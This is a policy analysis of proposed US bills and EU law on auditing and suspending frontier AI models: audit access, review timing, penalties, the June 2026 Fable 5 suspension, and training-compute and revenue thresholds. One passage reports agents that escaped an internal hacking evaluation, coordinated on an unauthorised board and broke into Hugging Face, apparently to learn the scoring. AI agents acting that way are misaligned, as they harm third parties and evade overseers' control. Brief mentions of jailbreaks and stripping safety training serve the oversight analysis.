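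Some of the work could go to people whom the president cannot fire. Only Congress can remove the head of the GAO before his 15-year term ends. But in 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so the GAO could examine the audit body but not give orders to developers. The president also cannot dismiss the staff of licensed verifiers, because they work for private firms. However, he could replace the under secretary who issues the licences with someone who interprets the grounds for revocation differently.

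## What the audit body may inspect, order and stop

A law that creates an auditor has to settle what the auditor may inspect, when, and what happens after a bad finding. Lawmakers can grant one of these powers without the others. Under S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Department could demand a developer's entire model but could not block its release based on test results. The Commerce Department did nearly the reverse in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to switch off two models and, by the company's account, offered only spoken evidence for doing so.

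### What each level of access reveals

With an ordinary customer's account, auditors can partly test the developer's claim that its new model cannot help a novice carry out a cyberattack. They can check whether the model refuses to help and how much effort it takes to get around the refusal. But if the model fails to write a working attack, they can't tell whether a filter stopped it or the model lacks the ability. This kind of access adds almost no danger, since any customer can do the same. The main security risk is to the government, because the developer can see every question in its logs and learn which attacks officials are worried about.

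Testing a version without safeguards lets auditors rule out the possibility that filters are hiding what the model can do, but logins to a model that refuses nothing are a target for theft. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and giving accounts only to named testers, which barely limits the auditors' work.

Some tests require the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. S. 2938, in the text from AGORA, would let the Energy Department demand them. Officials could then run the model on a classified network, where the developer could not watch, and retrain it as an attacker might. But a thief who obtained the weights could strip out the safeguards and run the model, and the developer could not cut him off. A government copy would give spies a second target. The NSA has lost control of its own hacking tools, so the government's copy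 would not necessarily be safer than the developer's. For most purposes, testing in a locked room at the developer's offices would be enough. The case for a government copy is strongest where the test questions are secret, as with nuclear weapons.

A compliance audit relies on training records, test logs and internal messages, which are often the only evidence of a trial whose result the company hid. The harm from a leak would be mostly commercial, because a rival would pay well for a training recipe, but a detailed account of how the filters work would also help an attacker.

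The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would license private verifiers, gives both its yearly auditors and its licensed verifiers access to unredacted records, systems and staff, but on different conditions. Under the U.S. House text, a developer may make the yearly auditor read documents on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who has no copy of a damning email will struggle if the company later disputes its contents. With a licensed verifier, the developer's precautions must be narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential information, and the verifier must disclose any material limit on what it could see.

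Interviews are inexpensive and easy to undervalue. An engineer can tell an auditor which test the team dropped and which document to ask for, while revealing little that would help a thief. Getting candid answers may be difficult, because staff often hold shares in these companies and the bill doesn't say whether a company lawyer may sit in.

### When the review takes place

Before training there is no model to test, but officials could inspect the training plan, the security of the building and the developer's rules for stopping. A veto at this stage would depend on a forecast of the model's abilities. Requiring advance notice of training is easier to defend, because it gives the audit body time to find testers.

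Most proposals put the review just before release, when the model can be tested and the public is not yet using it. A review at that point can come too late, because the developer may already have used the model internally for months, for instance to write software or to run experiments as an agent.

In July 2026 an unreleased model did serious damage. During an internal OpenAI evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,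 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Two days after OpenAI made this public, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after an incident. But the bill might not have applied to this attack. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. One could argue that the incident took place outside the test, since Hugging Face's servers were never part of it. But the bill also requires the system to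 have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and this model had earned nothing because it was not for sale.

Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would have done no better, because the NSA's review begins only when a developer prepares to release a model. The duty to cooperate in S. 2938 applies earlier, to anyone who has started training a large enough model. The Energy Department could therefore have asked to see this one, though the bill bars uncooperative developers only from releasing models.

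The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use. Large developers would send officials a summary of the risks from it, normally every three months, and licensed verifiers would have to assess it. Developers would also have to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, with no exception for tests. Officials could then demand an extra assessment. The deadline would have changed little in July, because OpenAI went public within about a day of tracing the attack to itself. But that was a week after the attack ended. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer notices a problem can't make up for slow detection, so an auditor needs to check the developer's monitoring beforehand.

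Requiring permission before any internal use would go too far. Developers constantly produce new versions and must run each one to find out whether it is dangerous, as OpenAI was doing, so officials asked to approve that first run would have to decide without test results. Safety rules in biology are a better guide, since they govern how a laboratory contains a dangerous experiment as well as what it may sell. An audit body could set minimum conditions for hacking tests, such as no route to the internet and a person watching the traffic, and inspect without warning. It would have to meet the same conditions itself, because its own testers would be asking models without safeguards to carry out attacks.

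Under the FRONTIER Act, review would continue after a model's release. A verifier would report at least every six months, and also within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. This is about as close as any current bill comes to continuous inspection.

### From publication to a ban

The mildest consequence of a bad audit is publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety. Officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, but the bill exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders would mostly see what the developer left in. Publication works if customers, investors or insurers react to it, but a buyer who wants the best coding model may not care much about its biosecurity risks.

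An order to fix the problem is stronger, but the FRONTIER Act is incomplete on this point. A verifier that finds a weakness recommends a repair. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier has seven more to say whether that is enough. The developer then sends the verifier's opinion to the under secretary. If the verifier finds the plan inadequate, the bill sets no clear penalty for going ahead anyway. The fines, of up to $1 million a day, are for breaking the company's own safety framework, shutting out the verifier or failing to report. The government can halt a model only when a catastrophe is present or impending. Fathom, which otherwise applauded the bill, asked for more tools to make companies close gaps earlier. That request is reasonable, because most of what auditors find will be too serious to ignore but well short of an imminent catastrophe.

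The European Union has filled this gap, at least in law. The AI Office can demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access or ignores such a demand. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, most of these powers under the AI Act apply only to models on the European market, so they are poorly suited to a case like the Hugging Face attack.

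Fines work only if they cost more than disobedience earns. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would take in about $4.6 million a day, so a $1 million fine would hurt but still leave defiance profitable. The bill sets a penalty of up to $10 million a day for ignoring an emergency order, and an individual who wilfully defies one could go to prison for up to ten years. The Kill Switch Act would impose fines of up to $20 million a day. A European fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, equal to 60 days of fines at the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

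Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending all work on a model or restricting it only for certain users, purposes or means of access. The order would also cover modified versions and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. It would have to state the conditions for ending it. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at the time.

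Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, would leave the decision to suspend a model to a federal judge in Washington, acting on a request from the Commerce Department. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft, summarising a Politico report of 16 October 2026. The draft would bar every department other than Commerce from suspending a model. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

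The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who can stop a model, and why | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | The commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays in use, and any existing order lapses |
| AEGIS Act | A company's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request, for an imminent risk | The model stays in use |
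| American AI Security Act | In House committees | The NSA, until the developer carries out its recommendations | The developer can release after 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
| S. 2938 | In a Senate committee | The statute itself, if the developer refuses to take part | A cooperating developer can release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | The Homeland Security Department, after an incident | The system keeps running |
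| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission, where a breach or a systemic risk warrants it | The model stays on the market |

Under every measure in the table, the developer may proceed if officials say nothing. The 2023 licensing plans would have made developers wait for approval, and none of these measures revives that requirement. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends in January. He will then join the House Democratic leadership, so the bill could return if it fails.

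### The June 2026 suspension

None of the American bills had become law when the US government stopped a frontier model for the first time. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had just released. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

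Lutnick was using export-control law, under which giving a foreigner access to sensitive technology counts as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence, and has often done so to stop shipments of computer chips to China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by listed countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not specify which such uses the models made possible. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits better. The essay adds that Anthropic might have relied on an exception for widely available software.

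Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority for the controls plausible and the facts unclear, which still seems right. Congress wrote the export laws mainly for things that cross a border, but Fable 5 stayed on Anthropic's servers while users abroad sent it queries. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before any court ruled on the arguments.

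The public account is one-sided because the government did not publish its reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. By its account, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, already known weaknesses, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. American and British officials had also helped to test the model's safeguards before launch.

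The decision was also quick inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require one to, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and, according to wording quoted by Tech Policy Press, restored access for the company's foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. Under Lutnick's terms, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols and releases for these and future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved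 American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council.

Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an order disclaiming any compulsory licensing of models. By the end of the month, one developer had needed a licence for two models and had promised to coordinate on its next releases. OpenAI was under no formal order, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that it also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said that he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Washington can evidently stop a model without an AI law, but in June it had no published standard from which other developers could have learned what to avoid.

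### Deadlines, burden of proof and the courts

Without the default approval in Gottheimer's bill, officials could block a product by delaying its review and never have to defend a refusal in court. But default approval also lets models through unreviewed if the NSA has too few teams. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six developers each release a new or substantially modified model every two months (the bill counts both). That makes 36 reviews a year, and a team that spends 60 days on each can finish about six, so the NSA needs six teams. If Congress pays for four, 12 models a year reach the public without a completed review. A developer could also use up the review period by handing over documents slowly, unless the period starts only when its file is complete.

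The FDA uses both kinds of default. A company can usually begin human trials of a new drug 30 days after applying unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. Doctors watch the few patients in the trial closely and can take them off the drug. AI law could make a similar distinction. If the agency misses its deadline, the law might let a developer offer its model to a limited group of customers through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access. The law should not let the developer publish the weights, because nobody can recall them.

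A similar choice is who should bear the burden of proof. Developers hold most of the evidence, so a developer seeking release can fairly bear it once the rules state how much risk it must rule out and against which attackers. No developer could prove that a model is completely safe. Anthropic said in its June statement that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that new releases would stop across the industry if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall. When officials withdraw a product that people already rely on, they should have to justify it. The FRONTIER Act requires this at a hearing after a provisional order. The secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", which is not a demanding test, and share the information behind the order. In June, even these requirements would have obliged the department to put its case in writing.

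Still, the FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic little help from the courts. A developer has 10 days to ask for the hearing, and the secretary, or an officer he appoints, has another 30 to hold it and decide. Except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, which could be as late as day 45. All of the June suspension would have fit inside that period. When a judge hears the case, the order stays in force unless the court rules otherwise, and the developer must show that the order is arbitrary or unlawful.

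The bill tries to stop officials from bypassing it by making its emergency section the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this limit would cover only restrictions imposed for that reason. Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence and did not mention catastrophe, or even cybersecurity. A future secretary could write the same letter, and Anthropic would have to persuade a court that the stated reason was not the real one.

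AEGIS avoids this by involving a judge before the government acts. That may not take long, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, but even a few hours would matter during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about two days. The greater difficulty is that a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh classified evidence about hacking or pathogens against the arguments of a company's well-paid experts. But the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, so a company out of favour at the White House has reason to want someone else to check the order soon. Congress could let the secretary's order take effect at once and lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge confirmed it. Officials could then act within the hour, and the company would not have to wait six weeks for a court.

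## Thresholds based on training compute and company size

Most laws and bills use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training to decide which models and developers an audit body has power over. Many also exempt developers with low revenue from the heavier duties. Lawmakers use these two numbers, which don't measure danger, because officials can check them early, when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is.

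### How the count works

Developers have to reserve chips and electricity months before a large training run, so they know in advance roughly how many operations it will take. The EU's AI Act therefore requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, even if training has not finished.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. The 2024 Senate bill for an AI Safety Review Office, in AGORA's text, would have required data centres to report themselves if they could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A centre of that size would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40 per cent. A company could keep what it was training secret, but it would struggle to hide a month of work by 100,000 chips from its landlord and power supplier.

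Training compute also roughly tracks a model's ability. Since about 2020, researchers have found that language models get better at predicting text, in a fairly regular way, as developers train them with more compute. The relation is much looser for any particular skill, such as writing an exploit.

Outsiders usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and N is the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for each token. To process one token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, but it works well. Meta reported that it trained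 Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same as Meta's figure.

Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. For example, a model with about one trillion parameters might use 49 billion for each token. Training it takes 6 × 49 billion, or 294 billion, operations per token, so it passes 10^25 operations only after about 34 trillion tokens and would need 340 trillion to pass 10^26. Developers have typically reported training sets in the tens of trillions of tokens, so this model could stay below a 10^26 threshold unless its developer added a great deal of further training. An outsider who wrongly used the full trillion parameters in the formula would estimate 2 × 10^26 operations for 34 trillion tokens, which is twice the American threshold, when the correct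 figure is a tenth of that threshold.

Kimi K2, released by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2025, was much better at programming than Meta's Llama 3.1 from a year earlier, though it was trained with about a thirteenth of the compute. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot reported training it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European threshold.

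### The lines in force and proposed

The table gives the main thresholds as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 operations | None | The Commission, up or down |
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year, for the heaviest duties | The legislature |
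| FRONTIER Act, large developer | In a House committee | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | The under secretary, but only up |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | In a House committee | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | The under secretary, but only up |
| S. 2938 | In a Senate committee | More than 10^26 | None | The energy secretary, if Congress approves |
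| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Compute worth more than $100 million | At least $500 million revenue from the system in the previous year | The Homeland Security Department, up or down |

New York's RAISE Act also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. So did Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill that died in the state Senate this year after the White House called it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The agreement among American lawmakers comes more from copying than from research. President Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 when no known model had reached it. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, on the theory that a small specialised model could be as dangerous as a large general one. None of the measures in the table has kept the lower threshold.

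Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models each threshold covers, because most large developers have stopped publishing their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates it from chips, spending and published clues, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. It estimated that only a few had passed 10^26 by that summer, most clearly xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. The numbers must be higher now. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 the American one. Even the low ends of these ranges are more models than a small office could examine closely.

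Company-size thresholds considerably reduce the number of companies covered. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The $100 million threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a compute threshold expressed in dollars, not a test of company size. The Act prices the compute used to develop a system at prevailing American cloud rates, whatever the developer actually paid. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, a little less than the threshold in the other federal bills. If cloud prices fell by 30 per cent a year, the same money would buy 1.5 × 10^26 operations two years later,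 so the compute threshold would roughly double without anyone deciding to raise it. At the original $2 rate, the trillion-parameter model in the worked case, trained on 34 trillion tokens, would cost about $14 million.

### How a dangerous model can stay below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models released from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. At three times a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, and would fall below the European threshold of 10^25 a few weeks later. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so after two years the developer would need between 3.6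 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations, few enough in either case for the model to fall outside a 10^26 rule.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the measured gain to improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. If this is right, the compute needed for a dangerous ability will fall more slowly than the average rate of progress implies, and the firms that get it first will mostly be those already above the threshold.

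A training-compute threshold does not count the compute that a developer or customer uses after training. Models that reason at length before they answer do better on hard problems the longer they run. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that a developer could often get the same performance with a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times more compute whenever the model runs. That would be a poor trade for a chatbot with millions of users, but it could be a very good one for somebody who wants to break into a single bank. Running many copies of a model can also make it more capable without raising its training figure. The figure for the model that attacked Hugging Face in July would have been the same whether one agent or 700 had joined the attack.

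Distillation is another way to avoid a compute threshold. A developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers to many questions, which gives the smaller model much of the large one's ability without most of the expense. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, to retrain several smaller open models. DeepSeek reported that one of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and programming.

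The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later training that the developer applies to a model. It does not mention the compute used when a larger model writes training examples for a smaller one, a process called distillation, or the compute used to train the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a smaller model made through distillation if the process had cost more than $5 million. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute a developer uses to generate training examples. This helps, but generating the examples takes far less compute than training the model that writes them.

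A compute threshold can miss important changes to an existing model and cover minor ones. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200, so a change that matters a great deal to an auditor may add little to the compute count. The FRONTIER Act, however, adds the compute from the original run to that of the later training. Read literally, the Act might make a university laboratory a frontier developer for spending a weekend adapting an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The European guidelines avoid this by making whoever modifies a model responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, about 7 × 10^25 operations in this example. That rule would exempt the laboratory, but it would also exempt a criminal who spent $200 removing a model's safety training.

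Ranking models by training compute can put the less dangerous one first, even when the same company released both within a year. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. GPT-5 was nevertheless the stronger model. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 as medium risk for help with biological and chemical weapons, but treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as high risk as a precaution. An official who ranked the two by compute would have inspected GPT-4.5 first. The case does not show that compute has stopped mattering, since reinforcement learning also uses more compute as developers extend it, and Epoch expected OpenAI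 to return to larger runs for that reason.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler knew about most of these problems when they defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, officials can measure it before release, and outsiders can verify it. They thought a model that exceeds the threshold should then be examined more closely, but that compute alone should not decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

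Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, replied a few weeks later in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that governments were claiming to know which abilities appear at which scale when nobody does. She cited small models that outperformed much larger older ones, and noted that no deployed model had yet reached 10^26. If governments insisted on using compute, she wanted thresholds that were updated as the field changed and combined with other measures of risk.

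Hooker's examples are good, but they count less against a compute threshold used as a filter, to select models for further examination, than against one used to decide which models are dangerous. A filter can catch a harmless model, in which case the developer wastes some money on tests and paperwork, but the harm is limited as long as the first duties are light. It can also miss a dangerous model, which then goes unexamined, and keeping the duties light does nothing to fix that. Hooker's small, efficient models are examples of this second mistake. Heim and Koessler therefore need some reason to think that such models will be rare, or at least late to appear.

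Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that when a new method makes training cheaper, small developers can reach an ability that only the largest had before, but the largest also use the method to go further. The largest developers will therefore usually discover a new dangerous ability first. If an auditor finds it in their models, governments have a year or two to prepare before a small laboratory can reproduce it. On this argument, compute thresholds work as an early warning. They do much less to control an ability once it has spread, because an agency that audits only models above the threshold would miss those below it with the same ability.

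Hooker's proposal for thresholds that move also has difficulties. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would at least keep the workload steady. They forecast 14 to 16 newly covered models a year between 2025 and 2028 if the law applied to every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. But officials would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies keep secret. The threshold would also rise whenever somebody trained a bigger model, so older models could drop below it while remaining just as able to help someone develop a pathogen.

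In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which combined a 10^26 threshold with strict safety duties, objecting that it regulated expensive models while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. A crude threshold is easier to accept when the duties are this light, but much harder to defend when it triggers a power to block release, as in the 2024 Senate bill, without a second test of what the model can do.

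### Covering the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models. The rules would cover developers that spend a large amount on AI research, and they suggested a threshold of something like $1 billion a year. Much of what an auditor needs to examine belongs to the company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models, and what managers do when staff report a problem. Officials would also have fewer arguments about whether a modified model counts as a new one, because the company stays the same when it retrains a model.

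A spending threshold also accounts for computing outside the final training run. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and very little on the final runs of models it released. Companies use these experiments to learn how to make the next model more cheaply. If the law set only a threshold for individual models, a developer could stay below it by training each one with just under 10^26 operations, but it could not easily run a leading laboratory on less than $1 billion.

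The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto, instead preferred thresholds based on compute, combined with other measures. It judged general thresholds based on the developer undesirable for now. Such thresholds can burden a big company that does little of concern and miss a small one with a dangerous product, whereas drug regulators don't exempt a drug because its maker has little money.

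American lawmakers have combined the two, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act changed the combination over the summer. Their June draft set a single company-size threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Every large developer would have had to hire a licensed verifier, as a June FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explained. The July bill keeps that duty only for very large developers, whose revenue must average about $1.7 billion a year over three years. A developer earning $600 million a year would have needed a licensed verifier under the draft, but would need only the yearly compliance audit under the bill. The bill also lowers the revenue test for the lower tier to an average of about $17 million a year, so it covers companies below the June threshold if they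 have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

The spending test covers money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether or not the company's accountants treat it as an investment. The cost of answering customers' questions doesn't seem to count. The revenue test is broader because it counts all of a company's revenue, and Google and Meta would meet it on advertising alone. Both tests also count affiliates, to stop a company from avoiding them by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read strictly, that would leave out a parent that owns its laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting error, and the Kill Switch Act's definition would fix it because it doesn't mention an intermediary.

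A laboratory that spends billions and earns almost nothing is the hard case. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It had no product and said it did not intend to release one before it had built a safe superintelligence. Its spending and training compute are not public, so the example used here is a similar, hypothetical laboratory that has spent $4 billion, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses that model only to design the next one.

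Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would meet the compute test and spend four times the lower tier's threshold. But it would fail the revenue test, which the bill also requires, so it would not have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or register with the under secretary. According to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every frontier developer must publish a report on its model when it deploys one, but this laboratory does not plan to deploy its model. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the commerce secretary could still order it to stop work on the model. But with no verifier inside the laboratory, the secretary would have to learn of the danger from the laboratory itself, a spy or a disgruntled employee.

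California's heavier duties and the Kill Switch Act would not apply to this laboratory either, because it has no revenue. The Act's revenue test would also delay coverage of new models. If a developer released a new model in February 2027, and the department treated it as a separate system, the Act could not cover it before January 2028, by which time the developer might well have replaced it.

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 handles the case best. The bill's text in AGORA has no company-size threshold, and its duties apply even if the model has not been released. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would also have covered the laboratory, because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training, but the final law adopted California's revenue test instead.

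Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a test based on a company's valuation, which reflects the profit investors hope it will make. Under her framework, which is not yet a bill, an AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to vote on each charter it granted. Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025, would need one. A company that sells scheduling software with a chatbot attached could also need one if it were valued at $1 billion or more, because the framework does not define an AI company.

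Revenue tests are usually meant to protect start-ups from paperwork they cannot afford. That makes sense for a company that has spent $5 million, but hardly for one that has spent $1 billion on chips and researchers. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, a generous estimate, it would add half a per cent to the larger company's bill. Congress could close most of the gap by making spending alone enough to put a company in the lower tier.

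Foreign developers are harder to measure on any of these scales. American officials can estimate the compute behind an open model from its published size and amount of training data, as with Kimi K2. It would be much harder for them to check the accounts of a private company in Beijing, and a company that gives its model away may have little revenue.

### Thresholds that can only rise

Any fixed threshold will go out of date, so it matters who can change it. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but its text gives no power to lower them. The summary from Trahan's office describes the same authority. Every two years, the under secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation.

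The bill's instructions for setting thresholds are poorly suited to a power that only allows the under secretary to raise them. The under secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If the under secretary's staff found in 2029 that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help a novice make a nerve agent, the bill would require a published finding that no increase is warranted. The under secretary could not bring those models under the law and would have to ask Congress to amend it.

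There is a case for raising thresholds. The compute used to train the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models and could leave an audit office with too many to review. But efficiency gains also mean that a given danger needs less compute every year. A single threshold can't track both, because it would have to rise to cover only the most advanced models and fall to keep covering a particular danger. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

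Congress may have wanted to prevent the office from lowering thresholds. An office with that power could bring new companies under federal law without a vote in Congress, and investors in small developers would like assurance that it won't. But Congress could keep a check on the office without banning reductions. It can already overturn a new regulation by joint resolution, though the president can veto the resolution. It could also delay any reduction by a year, or limit newly covered developers to reporting duties at first.

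The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and can also designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users. The Kill Switch Act would require the Homeland Security Department to update the act's definitions every year. The department could widen or narrow them, but would have to consider the burden on small firms and the abilities of the systems. S. 2938 is the most rigid, because the energy secretary's new definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The 2024 Senate bill allowed the commerce secretary only to recommend changes. California's technology department will likewise advise the legislature every year from 2027, and the legislature will decide.

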